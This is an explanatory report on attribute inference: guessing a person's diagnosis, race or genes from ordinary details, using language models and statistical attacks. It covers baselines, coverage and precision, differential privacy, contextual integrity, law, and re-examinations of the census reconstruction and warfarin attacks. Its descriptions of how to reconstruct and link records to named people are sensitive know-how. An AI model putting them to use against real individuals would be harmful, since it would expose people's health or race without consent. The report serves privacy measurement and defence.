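# Guessing a Person's Diagnosis from Ordinary Details with Language Models, and Measuring the Risk

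## The question and the terms it needs

Attribute inference means using known facts about a person to work out another fact that they would usually keep private. The private fact is called the sensitive attribute. It might be an income or a political view, but in this report it is mostly a medical condition. The known facts are called the public details, and they include anything the guesser already has, such as the person's age, sex or job, or a symptom that a friend mentioned. Doctors and neighbours have always made such guesses. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose, can now make them in seconds for anyone who asks.

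Suppose someone knows a stranger's age, sex and one symptom, and asks a language model which of 47 diseases the stranger has. A random guess would be right about 2% of the time. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran this test in *Cliopatra* on 100 synthetic patients with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which named the right disease for 22 of them. When they added one worked example per disease to the instructions, the count rose to 36. The model had no access to any of these patients' records, and it had to answer every time. Without the examples, it did about ten times better than chance but was still wrong for 78 patients.

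### A guess, an inference and a leak

A correct answer doesn't show how the guesser reached it, and some correct answers are luck. Someone who picks a diagnosis from the list at random will be right for about two patients in a hundred without using any information about them.

Most of the model's 22 came from general medical knowledge. Some diseases strike mainly the old, some mainly women, and a stiff neck fits a few entries on the list far better than the rest. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) formalizes this kind of guessing for an adversary who has some details about a person and knows how facts are related in a population, but knows nothing else about that person. If *v* stands for the details and *t* for the unknown attribute, the adversary guesses the value of *t* for which Pr[*t* | *v*] is largest, which is the most common value among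 people who share those details. Jayaraman and Evans call this imputation, the survey statistician's word for filling in blanks. They reserve "attribute inference" for an adversary who can also query a model trained on the person's own record. Other authors use "attribute inference" for both, which is more convenient here.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual example of an inference based on research that did not use the person's own data. Medical research showed that smoking causes cancer, and it did so before Mr. S, who is 40, was born. Anyone who learns that he smokes can therefore conclude that his risk is high.

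A leak is information that reaches the guesser only because the person's own data went into something, such as a published table, a trained model, or a summary of people's chats. One can check for a leak by removing the person's data, remaking the table, model, or summary, and repeating the guess. If the guess is just as good, nothing leaked.

### Why "39% of cases" means little alone

Real attacks combine all of this, so a success rate means little without a baseline. Annamalai and colleagues also built an attack on a system that summarises what people discuss with an AI assistant, and in one configuration it found the target's disease in 39% of cases. That is 37 percentage points better than blind choice, but the model already guessed correctly in 22% of cases from age, sex and symptom alone, so the summaries added 17 points.

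The 17 depends on how good the guesser is, and a guesser with worked examples reached 36. One cannot simply subtract 36 from 39, because the attack falls back on guessing when the summaries reveal nothing, so a better guesser would raise the attack's score too. A hundred patients is also a small sample. By the usual formula, 22 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 31%.

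A very high accuracy figure can be just as uninformative. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) imagine an attack that predicts people's sex from a dataset of professions. The targets are all construction workers, 98% of whom are men, so the attack is right 98% of the time by always answering "male". They rate it as neutral for privacy, which seems right.

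### The measures, on ten invented people

In the table below, ten people each have one of five conditions. The baseline guesser is an adversary with the public details but no leaked information, and it predicts a condition for everyone. The attack has leaked information for only some people and makes no prediction for the others.

| Person | True condition | Baseline guesser | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
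| A | asthma | asthma (right) | no prediction |
| B | asthma | asthma (right) | no prediction |
| C | asthma | asthma (right) | asthma (right) |
| D | asthma | migraine (wrong) | no prediction |
| E | migraine | migraine (right) | no prediction |
| F | migraine | asthma (wrong) | migraine (right) |
| G | diabetes | asthma (wrong) | diabetes (right) |
| H | diabetes | diabetes (right) | no prediction |
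| I | gout | diabetes (wrong) | gout (right) |
| J | epilepsy | migraine (wrong) | asthma (wrong) |

The success rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of people in the test. The baseline guesser gets 5 of the 10 people right, or 50%, and the attack gets 4 right, or 40%.

Coverage is the share of people for whom a method makes a prediction. It is 100% for the guesser and 50% for the attack. The attack makes no prediction for the other five people, so its abstention rate is also 50%.

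Precision is the share of predictions that are correct. The guesser's precision is again 50%, because it always answers. The attack's is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Success rate equals precision times coverage, which for the attack is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The guesser therefore has a higher success rate than the attack but much lower precision. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from ordinary question answering. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model has better precision, but its success rate is 4.95%, against 72% for the second. Its higher precision doesn't prove that it is better at selecting which questions to answer, because the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence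 was highest. The paper's remedy is to compare the models at matched coverage, meaning when both answer the same share of questions.

When the predictions are about people rather than questions, there are two ways to match coverage, and they can give different results. The first, which Annamalai and colleagues use, scores the guesser on exactly the people for whom the attack made a prediction. In the table those are C, F, G, I and J. The guesser is right only about C, so its precision is 20% against the attack's 80%. The second lets the guesser choose its own five surest cases. If those are A, B, D, E and H, it gets four right and ties with the attack. The first comparison helps show whether a leak revealed something about those particular people. The second is more relevant to someone who wants victims and does not care who they are.

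The gain over baseline is the attack's success rate minus the baseline guesser's on the same people. Here the attack's gain is minus 10 points, even though it got F, G and I right where the guesser failed. This figure is misleading because the attack's abstentions count as failures. If the attack uses the guesser's answer wherever it abstained, it also gets A, B, E and H right, for a total of eight people out of ten and a gain of 30 points. A gain therefore means little unless both methods answered for everyone or the coverage is reported beside it.

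An attack with low coverage can still do harm. Francis and Wagner cite a well-known study of film ratings released by Netflix, in which the researchers had very high confidence in their identification of only 2 out of 50 targets. An accuracy score averaged over all 50 might well have made the attack look safe, despite the risk to those two people.

Two more comparisons test whether the attack's correct answers came from a leak. The non-member baseline runs the same attack on ten other people whose data the system never held. The control run repeats the attack on the original ten people after removing the conditions from their data. Any answers that are still correct did not come from the sensitive information.

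Papers use different terms for these measures. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of how language models decline to answer, defines coverage as above but calls precision "reliable accuracy". *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) uses "coverage" loosely for several related measures and calls the success rate defined here the "prediction rate".

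The base rate is how common a condition is in the group being tested. Four of the ten people have asthma, so answering "asthma" every time is right for 40% of them, twice the rate expected from guessing at random among the five conditions. This takes no medical knowledge beyond knowing which condition is most common.

Base rates matter even more when the question is yes or no. In their 2024 paper, Francis and Wagner give an example of guessing whether a person's record is in a dataset, and the same arithmetic applies to guessing whether a person has a disease. Suppose a test given to 2,000 people catches every true case and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If half the group has the disease, the test flags 1,000 people correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of about 95%. If 1% has it, the same test flags 20 correctly and 99 wrongly, and precision falls to about 17%.

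### Where the question came from

Predicting private traits from everyday data is older than language models. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 Likes each. It reduced each person's Likes to at most 100 numbers and fitted standard regressions to predict traits from those. The scores were 95% for telling African Americans from Caucasian Americans, 88% for gay from straight men and 85% for Democrats from Republicans. None of the traits was a diagnosis; the nearest was the use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes, where scores ran from 65% to 73%. These scores are areas under the curve, not the share of people labelled correctly. The area under the curve is the chance that, given one random person from each group, the model ranks the two in the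 right order, so random guessing scores 50%. Only 4.3% of the men counted as gay, going by their profiles. An area of 88% could come from a model that flags 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men. Among 1,000 men, such a model would flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the others, a precision of 15%. Labelling every man straight would be right for nearly 96% of them.

The first broad test of language models on personal attributes came a decade later. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) had models infer eight attributes, none of them a diagnosis, from what people had written on Reddit. The models didn't need a purpose-built training set like the one Kosinski and colleagues had assembled. In 2026, Annamalai and colleagues needed to know how often their attack on chat summaries would have succeeded by guesswork. Nobody had the exact odds linking their patients' ages,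 sexes and symptoms to diseases, so they used a strong model's guess instead. Their baseline was therefore the kind of educated guess from ordinary details that the 2013 work had treated as the threat.

### Who a guess can hurt

Kosinski and colleagues describe a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and send them offers. They point out that maternity vouchers could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to a family that would punish her for it, and could bring her the same punishment if she were not pregnant. A guessed diagnosis can do similar harm. If correct, it can reveal a condition to an employer, insurer or former partner whom the person had good reason not to tell. Staab and colleagues worry that someone could link an inferred fact, such as a person's mental health, to a real name and use it for profiling or stalking.

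At the success rates above, most guesses are wrong. A guesser who ran the 47-disease test on 100 strangers and believed every answer would assign the wrong disease to 78 of them. Those 78 people would probably never find out, so they could not correct the mistake. Precision also matters because an attacker who knows which answers to trust can do a lot of harm to a few people, while one who cannot tell will do less harm to each of many people, mostly on the basis of wrong guesses.

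The law in at least one American state covers some of these inferences even when no data has leaked. Washington's My Health My Data Act, from 2023, defines consumer health data to include information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" (Washington State Legislature, *RCW 19.373.010*). *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2025) applies this definition to the retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" and counts the score as protected data. A record of someone buying toilet paper is ordinarily not health data, but a company's inference about that person's health from the purchase could be. The Act's main rules on collecting and sharing such data bind companies and other legal entities that do business in the state, so they would mostly not apply to an acquaintance who types someone's age, sex and symptom into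 a chatbot out of curiosity.

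## When a correct guess counts as a privacy loss

An acquaintance who types someone's age, sex and symptom into a chatbot may get the correct diagnosis. Researchers disagree about whether this is a loss of privacy, and the two sides would test the chatbot differently. Many people who design protections for published statistics hold that a guess from general knowledge is not a privacy loss, however accurate it is. Others hold that a woman loses privacy when her employer works out her diagnosis, whatever method the employer used.

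### The smoker and the insurer

The usual argument for the first view is a parable in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011). A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, rise as a result. This harms her, but her premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so her participation did not cause the harm. The study also helps her, because it leads her to join a programme to stop smoking.

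Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, most of them at the US Census Bureau, make the same point in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). Their example is smokers born after the first Cancer Prevention Study ended in 1972, who are in the same position as Mr. S. They conclude that an unwanted inference is a breach only if including the person's own information caused it.

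Dwork explains why a stricter standard, that a release teach nobody anything new about Mary, would fail. Encryption can hide a message from an eavesdropper and still let the recipient read it, because they are different people. With published statistics, the analyst and the adversary are the same party. An insurer can learn whatever an honest researcher can learn about smokers like Mary, so a rule that protected her from the finding would also rule out the study.

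This argument had a practical test in 2021, when Kenny and colleagues predicted the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. Predictions that used the Census Bureau's newly protected data were as accurate as those that used the older data, and the researchers took this as a sign that the new protection might not cover everyone. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply with ten signatories, argued that the protection was supposed to leave such patterns intact, and that to object was "to define science to be a privacy attack". It added that the prediction is not really about the individual, since it changes when she moves house or changes her name. That last point is weak for diagnoses, because a person cannot change her age, and a prediction that would change if her details did can still be right about her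 today.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy turns the idea of "caused by the person's own data" into mathematics. Dwork gives the definition this way. A randomized procedure K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one row, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

- K is whatever turns the private data into something public, such as a table of counts or a trained model. It has to use some randomness.
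- D and D′ are two versions of the data, one with a particular person's row and one without it.
- S is any collection of results that someone might care about, for example "all the outputs that would make an insurer refuse her".
- Pr is a probability over K's own random choices. The people in the data are fixed.
- ε (epsilon) is a number that the data holder chooses, and exp(ε) is 2.718 raised to that power. At ε = 0 the person's row makes no difference at all, and since the same holds for every row, the output carries no information about anyone.

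Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the limit keeps her row from making any output much more or much less likely.

Kifer and colleagues use the example of a count of 52-year-old women, which is 523 with a woman called Jessie and 522 without her. An exact count would reveal that Jessie is in the data to anyone who knew about the other 522. Suppose the bureau instead adds a random whole number, which may be negative, and each step away from zero makes the number 2.718 times less likely. This satisfies the definition at ε = 1. The published figure is then 523 about 46% of the time if Jessie is in the data and about 17% of the time if she isn't. The ratio is 2.7, so seeing 523 is only weak evidence that she is there.

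Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *A Note on Differential Privacy*, restate the guarantee in terms of what an observer believes. They compare running K on the real data with running it on the same data after the person's record has been replaced with a fixed default record. The observer starts with the same beliefs in both cases, which can draw on any outside knowledge, and updates them correctly on seeing the output. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that if ε is small, the observer reaches nearly the same conclusions either way.

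Suppose the question is whether a woman has diabetes, and the replacement is her own record with the entry changed to "no diabetes". The observer's odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. They depend on how likely the published output was if she has diabetes and how likely it was if she does not. Changing her entry does not affect the second likelihood and changes the first by a factor of at most exp(ε). At ε = 1, the odds with her true record are therefore at most about 2.7 times the odds with the changed record. The table gives the highest belief this allows.

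| Belief without her true record | Highest belief at ε = 0.1 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 94% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99% |

These are upper bounds, and most releases will change an observer's beliefs much less. But the last column shows that "differentially private" means little without a value for ε.

The bound also depends on the version of the definition. Kasiviswanathan and Smith count replacing one record as a single step, whereas Dwork counts adding or removing one, so a replacement takes two steps. Under Dwork's version the odds could change by a factor of exp(2ε), or about 7.4 at ε = 1, which would take the observer from 10% to 45%. Losses also add up over releases, so by the simplest accounting, ten releases from the same data at ε = 1 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10, which allows the odds to change by a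 factor of about 22,000.

The definition does not limit what anyone can learn about people like her. Suppose an insurer thinks that any adult has a 1% risk of some cancer, and a large study with ε = 1 then puts the risk for smokers at 15%. The insurer's odds for Mary, a smoker, rise about 17-fold. This does not break the guarantee, because the factor of 2.7 applies to the difference between running the study with and without Mary's record, not to the change in the insurer's beliefs. In a study of thousands, random noise equivalent to a few people hides whether any one person took part but barely changes the 15% estimate.

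A correct guess is harder to classify when the person's relatives are in the data. Francis and Wagner hold that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of someone who is not in it, provided that person is also independent of everyone who is. A woman whose sister's record shows a hereditary disease does not meet this condition. If four members of a family are in the data, differential privacy with ε = 1 per person allows their records together to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to exp(4), about 55.

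### The attribute inference game

The same with-or-without comparison gives a way to score attacks on trained models. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set it up as a game:

1. Draw a random group of people from a population and train a model on their records.
2. Flip a coin. On one side, pick a target from the training group. On the other, pick a target from the population at large.
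3. Give the adversary the target's public details, the model, the size of the training group and full knowledge of how facts are distributed in the population, but not the coin's result.
4. The adversary wins by naming the target's sensitive attribute.

They define the adversary's advantage as its success rate on people from the training group minus its success rate on people from the population, which is the non-member baseline. They also give an alternative that subtracts the success rate of a guesser who never sees the model.

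The two measures can differ a lot. In an invented example, an attack guesses correctly for 45% of the people in the training data and 42% of the people outside it, while a guesser without the model would be correct for 30%. The first measure gives an advantage of 3 points (45 − 42) and the second gives 15 (45 − 30). The 12-point difference comes from what the adversary learned about the population from the model.

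Yeom and colleagues prefer the first measure because the second goes up whenever a model learns a true general trend, and they attribute that part of the adversary's success to patterns that already existed. They admit that their choice has a flaw, since an adversary can raise its score by deliberately answering badly when it suspects the target is an outsider. They reply that an adversary who can tell insiders from outsiders has already found a privacy loss.

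Differential privacy limits this first measure. If the model were trained with ε = 0.1, defined for datasets that differ by replacing one record, and guesses were right for 42% of outsiders, they would be right for at most about 46% of insiders. The guarantee would not limit the success rate on outsiders, which could just as well be 90%.

One of their own results shows the difficulty. They analyse an attack on a model that predicts a number, such as a patient's yearly medical costs. The adversary knows the patient's true cost and other details, tries each possible diagnosis in the model, and picks the one whose prediction best fits the true cost, allowing for how common each diagnosis is. If the model fits its training patients more closely than others, the attack does better on them and the advantage is positive. But if the diagnosis has a very large effect on cost, the adversary is right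 almost every time, both for patients in the training data and for those outside it, so the advantage falls towards zero and the measure shows almost no privacy loss.

### The case that the guess is itself the harm

People who find that result absurd usually appeal to contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, meaning flow that conforms to the norms of a particular social setting. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer. Under this theory, information can be shared without a loss of privacy if it stays within the settings where people expect it to go.

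A colleague hears over lunch about a woman's stiff neck, enters it into a chatbot with her age and sex, and gets the correct diagnosis. Although nobody opened her medical records, her illness is now known at work, where the norms would have kept it private. The result is the same as if someone had stolen her hospital file, and in either case she may be passed over for a promotion.

Huang and colleagues study AI assistants that write messages for their users. They count it as a violation whenever the recipient can infer a sensitive condition, whether the message stated it or only implied it, because the recipient cannot unlearn it. In their example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions the disease, but the travel coordinator can work it out. Their scoring is more cautious than this principle,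 since they report only the increase in correct guesses over a control run without the sensitive records.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have neglected this kind of harm. Of the 1,322 papers on privacy and AI that they classified from the previous decade, 92% dealt with models memorizing their training data or with protecting chats from direct exposure. Less than 8% dealt with the other three kinds of incident on their list, one of which is a model deducing sensitive facts from innocuous ones. They describe the victim of such a deduction as a bystander, who may never have used the model or given it any information.

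A second group of critics accepts the statisticians' framework but questions one of its assumptions. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, point out that differential privacy assumes that learning about one person from other people's records is harmless, and they examine how much private information can leak that way. Jayaraman and Evans go further, arguing that it is fair to call such inferences "science" only if the adversary already knew the science. They count it as a privacy risk when an adversary learns a link between public details and private facts from a model and then guesses better about a particular person, whether or not that person was in the training data.

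They found evidence of this in a model trained on Texas hospital records. An adversary picked the 100 patients it thought most likely to be Hispanic. With 50 sample records and no model, 24% of its picks were correct, roughly what picking at random would give. With the same 50 records and access to the model's internal workings, 50% were correct. With 5,000 sample records the model hardly helped, as 62% were correct without it and 64% with it. Training with differential privacy did not remove the risk. Ethnicity is not a diagnosis, but a model could leak a link between symptoms and a disease in the same way if that link is not yet in the textbooks. For common diseases, a language model trained on the medical literature is more like the adversary with 5,000 records, which gained little from the hospital model.

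### What each side can answer

Defenders of differential privacy have a good reply about responsibility. Kifer and colleagues separate privacy, a person's control over access to information about herself, from confidentiality, a data holder's duty not to disclose what it has collected. Computer scientists say "privacy" when they mean confidentiality. A hospital can be strict about confidentiality and still have no power over what a patient's colleague deduces from her stiff neck, even if it deletes every record it holds.

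Contextual integrity also doesn't fit a guess neatly. Under the theory, a privacy violation is an improper flow of information, and every flow here was proper. She mentioned her neck to a colleague who knew roughly how old she was, and nobody passed on the diagnosis. To count the guess as a violation, we have to extend the theory to cover a deduction that creates new health information in the wrong place, which is reasonable. The theory also doesn't include a way to measure the harm, so anyone measuring it has to choose one, and the natural choice is how often the guess is right.

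The critics have the stronger argument on whether their view would outlaw science. Someone can think the colleague did wrong and still welcome the study that made the guess possible. Publishing a link between a symptom and a disease is subject to different norms from applying that link to a named woman at work. Mary's insurer may be entitled to ask whether she smokes even if her employer is not.

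The guarantee also has an odd consequence because it holds for each participant separately. No single smoker's record changed the finding, but if all the smokers had stayed away, the insurer would have learned nothing. Their premiums therefore went up even though no individual's decision to take part affected them. Differential privacy does not protect against this, and could not do so without making the study useless.

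The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns fault and the other concerns harm. Guessing a person's diagnosis from age, sex and one symptom may leave that person worse off, even though no database is to blame.

### How the law treats an inferred diagnosis

European Union law mostly protects the person whose diagnosis is guessed. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health data and a few other sensitive kinds, and the Court of Justice has applied it to facts that can only be deduced. In *OT* (2022) the Court held that the rule covers publishing data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name. In *Meta Platforms* (2023) it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health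 data, even where the medicine needs no prescription and the buyer may be ordering for someone else. A company that guesses a customer's diagnosis is therefore probably handling health data even if it guesses wrong, though the regulation exempts purely personal activity, which may cover a guess by a curious acquaintance. A leaked draft of the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the regulation would have limited the rule to data that reveal a condition directly, but the published proposal left that change out. The United States has no general rule of this kind. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health insurers, most health-care providers and their contractors, so it does not cover guesses by outsiders. Some states go further. Washington's act covers health facts that a company infers, and California's consumer privacy law counts inferences used to profile a consumer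 as personal information.

European guidance on anonymous data leans the other way, at least as Francis and Wagner read it. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities named inference as one of three tests for whether a released dataset is anonymous, and defined it as the possibility of deducing an attribute "with significant probability". Francis and Wagner take "significant" to allow ordinary statistical guessing. They argue that even if an attacker guesses wrong about a person without her data and right with it, she is still protected if the attack is no more precise overall, because the attacker cannot tell that this guess is one of the correct ones. That protects her from an attacker who needs to be sure, but not from an employer who acts on suspicion.

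### What to report

A hospital deciding whether to release a dataset, or a company deciding whether to switch on a feature, needs to know the gain over baseline, because withholding the dataset or feature would prevent that gain. Someone deciding whether to mention a symptom at work needs the total success rate instead, since it measures how often a colleague using a chatbot would guess the diagnosis correctly.

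A total without a baseline can mislead, as the 39% for the attack on chat summaries did, and so can a gain without the total. In the invented attack above, the adversary was right for 45% of people and the guesser for 30%. If a better language model raises the guesser to 40% and the adversary stays at 45%, the gain falls from 15 points to 5, but no patient is safer. A fair test includes both figures for the same people, along with the coverage. A non-member baseline also lets the tester split the gain into what the system revealed about individuals and what it revealed about people in general. Differential privacy can limit only the first part.

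## Earlier attack claims measured again against guessing

Several attacks that looked serious when their results came out look much weaker when compared with a fair guess. The best-known case concerns race, but it has the same form as guessing a diagnosis. The public details are a person's address, age and sex, and the sensitive attribute is the race and ethnicity they reported in the 2010 US census.

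### The census reconstruction attack

The US Census Bureau publishes counts of residents for every census block, the smallest area it reports on. Some blocks have one resident and others have more than a thousand. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, describe how an outsider could work back from the counts to the people:

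1. Take 34 of the published sets of tables and have software search for a list of individual residents that would produce exactly those counts.
2. Match the list by block, sex and age to a file of names and addresses, such as one that marketing companies sell.
3. Copy the race and ethnicity from the matching record to the named person.

The first step can be done without software for one block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows a single resident, who is White, another shows that the resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is non-Hispanic.

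An early version of this attack led the Bureau to redesign its protections for the 2020 census. In 2019 John Abowd, then a senior official there, reported that 17% of the rebuilt records were exact matches. Francis and Wagner object that this figure could describe an attack that is right 17% of the time about everyone, or one that is always right about 17% of people. They add that rebuilding records doesn't necessarily harm anyone. If candidate A gets 500 votes and candidate B gets 600, anyone can reconstruct all the ballots by writing down 500 A's and 600 B's, without learning how any person voted.

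Fuller figures came out in 2021, after Alabama sued the Bureau. With commercial data, the attack had a precision of 38% and a success rate of 18%, which implies coverage of about 47%. With the Bureau's confidential list of names and addresses, precision was 75% and the success rate was 64%.

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, then tried the much simpler method of looking up a person's block and guessing its most common race and ethnicity, skipping blocks where fewer than five people belonged to that group. This needs only an address, and it had 75% precision at 98% coverage. It works because most Americans live on blocks where most people share their race and ethnicity. For 11% of people the guess was virtually certain to be right.

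Comparing 38% with 75% is unfair to the Bureau, though. The 38% comes from commercial files, and only 37% of their usable records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band. Francis assumed correct addresses, so the comparable precision for the attack is 75%, the same as his. Francis and Wagner also compared the attack's 64% with the guess's 98%, but the 98% includes wrong predictions and the 64% doesn't. Counting only correct predictions, the guess's rate was about 74%. The guess is still more accurate and uses less information, but the gap is 10 points rather than 34.

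### The Bureau's reply

Abowd and colleagues later added two guessing methods to their own test. One always guesses the block's majority race and ethnicity. The other guesses at random in proportion to the block's racial and ethnic mix, so in a block that is 90% White it guesses "White" about 90% of the time.

| People tested | Source of names and addresses | Number tested | Attack's coverage | Attack's precision | Majority guess | Proportional guess |
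|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with usable data | commercial | 286.7 million | 58% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone with usable data | census | 276.0 million | 97% | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed residents | commercial | 908,000 | 65% | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed residents | census | 3.4 million | 72% | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, the critics were right. The majority guess beats the attack that uses commercial data and nearly ties with the attack that uses correct addresses.

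The reply relies on the last two rows. The most exposed residents live in blocks where only one list of people fits the tables. Each is the only person of their sex and age band in the block and differs from its majority in race or ethnicity. With commercial data they number 908,000, about 0.3% of the population. The attack made predictions for 587,000 of them and got 560,000 right.

When a block has only one woman aged 30 to 34, everything the attacker learns about her race comes from her own census form, not from general knowledge. If she had not answered the census, the tables would show no woman of that age there, and the attacker would have no record to match to her name.

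The 95% somewhat overstates the attack's accuracy. The Bureau picked these people by looking at their true answers, and in the commercial test it kept only those whose block in the commercial file agreed with the census. A real attacker could do neither and would be wrong more often. The majority guess was almost bound to fail on people chosen for differing from the majority. The proportional guess is the fairer comparison, and the attack beats it by about 75 points, too large a gap for the selection to explain.

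Another critic, Muralidhar (2022), had attacked the first step, arguing in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of different lists fit the same tables, so the Bureau's list was an arbitrary choice. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much any two lists that fit the tables could differ. If ages are grouped into bands, only one list is possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, which have 97 million residents. Across the whole country, at most about 20% of records could differ.

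Both sides now accept that correctly guessing a person's details from a block's majority is not a breach, and that an attack has to do better than such a guess. Francis and Wagner call the new attack a meaningful vulnerability, though "arguably not a meaningful risk". They still see no evidence that the original attack was a meaningful vulnerability, and they suspect that the Bureau could have found a less disruptive fix than its redesign.

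The redesign stopped the leak by adding random noise to the counts under differential privacy. When the Bureau applied it to the 2010 data, the attack's precision on the most exposed residents fell to about 22%, roughly what the proportional guess achieves. Swapping half of all households between locations, a stronger version of the old method, left the precision at 76%. Francis's majority guess worked as well on the noisy data as on the old data, except in the smallest blocks.

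The dispute has since become political. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (Desfontaines) reports that the US Department of Commerce banned noise in all Census Bureau statistics in June 2026. Under the order, broader categories are the preferred alternative, and the Bureau may withhold figures as a last resort. Wang (2026) reported that the order could reduce the public data available for redistricting and other uses, and Bureau officials later conceded that it would prevent the release of some data.

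### Counting what the attacker already knew

Francis and Wagner found a different mistake in a 2017 study of phone records by Xu and colleagues. Phone companies sell counts of the phones in each area at each hour. Xu and colleagues rebuilt individuals' movements from such counts and reported that 73% to 91% of each rebuilt track was correct. They also wrote that a person's two most frequent locations, usually home and work, would single out over 95% of the tracks.

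An attacker who uses home and work to find someone's track already knows those two places, which make up 75% of the track if people spend about ten hours a day at home and eight at work. The test should have covered only the other hours. Francis and Wagner could not get the data to check this, so their 75% figure is an assumption about ordinary days, but the study contains no evidence against it. The same mistake would occur in a test of diagnosis guessing that gave the guesser a symptom and then counted it as a fact the guesser had found.

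### The warfarin study

The right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, varies up to tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes. Researchers have published formulas that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines and two genetic markers. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether someone could run such a formula backwards to find out a patient's genes.

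Their attacker knows the formula, the patient's actual dose, some background details and how common each genetic variant is. As in the attack on medical costs, the attacker tries each variant in the formula and picks the one that best fits that dose, allowing for how common the variant is. The attack gives an answer for every patient.

One marker, in a gene called VKORC1, has three variants. Guessing the most common one every time is correct for 36% of patients. The attack was correct for up to 58% of the 2,644 patients whose records were used to build the formula, a gain of up to 22 points. For the other marker, guessing the most common variant is correct for 75% of patients, and the attack did no better.

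Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on 853 patients whose records had not gone into the formula, and its accuracy on the VKORC1 marker was only 3 points lower. A gap that small could be chance in groups of this size, but they found a similar average gap when they divided the patients in 100 other ways. So about 19 of the 22 points came from a general link between genes and dose, which works equally well for patients whose records weren't used, and about 3 came from the patients' own records. Some of the 19 may come from ordinary guessing, because the 36% baseline ignored the patient's race, age, height and weight, which the attacker knew.

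Francis and Wagner call the 3 points negligible. The difference between 22 and 3 matters for patients because protecting against a leak can endanger them. When Fredrikson and colleagues added enough noise to the formula to hide the markers, the simulated risk of death rose by up to 26% compared with the standard practice of giving everyone the same starting dose. A hospital that treated all 22 points as a leak might accept a more dangerous formula to prevent guesses that came mostly from pharmacology.

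### The non-member baseline, step by step

The 853 outsiders served as a non-member baseline. Since a dataset cannot leak facts about unconnected people who are not in it, whatever an attacker infers about them must come from general patterns. Francis and Wagner turn this into a procedure for anyone about to release a dataset:

1. Choose some people at random and remove their records from the raw data.
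2. Use the remaining raw records to build the best possible predictor of the sensitive attribute from the public details.
3. Apply the predictor to the people removed in step 1.
4. Put their records back, prepare the full dataset for release with its planned protections, and run the attack on the same people.
5. Compare the two precisions, counting only the people for whom the attack made a prediction.

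They report the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the attack achieved, (attack − baseline) / (1 − baseline). An attack with 75% precision against a baseline of 50% scores 0.5, and so does one with 97% against 94%. This score makes attacks easy to compare but hides whether the gain was 25 points or 3, so a report should also give both precisions.

The warfarin study and most earlier work ran the same attack on insiders and outsiders. Francis and Wagner instead build their baseline from the raw data, which usually gives a similar baseline but sometimes a much higher one. They tested this on records of 10,127 bank customers, 3,039 of whom they removed. For card balance, a predictor built from the raw records was right almost every time, while one built from an artificial copy of the data was right about 20% of the time. An attack with 50% precision would look like a leak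 compared with the 20% baseline, but harmless compared with the raw-data baseline.

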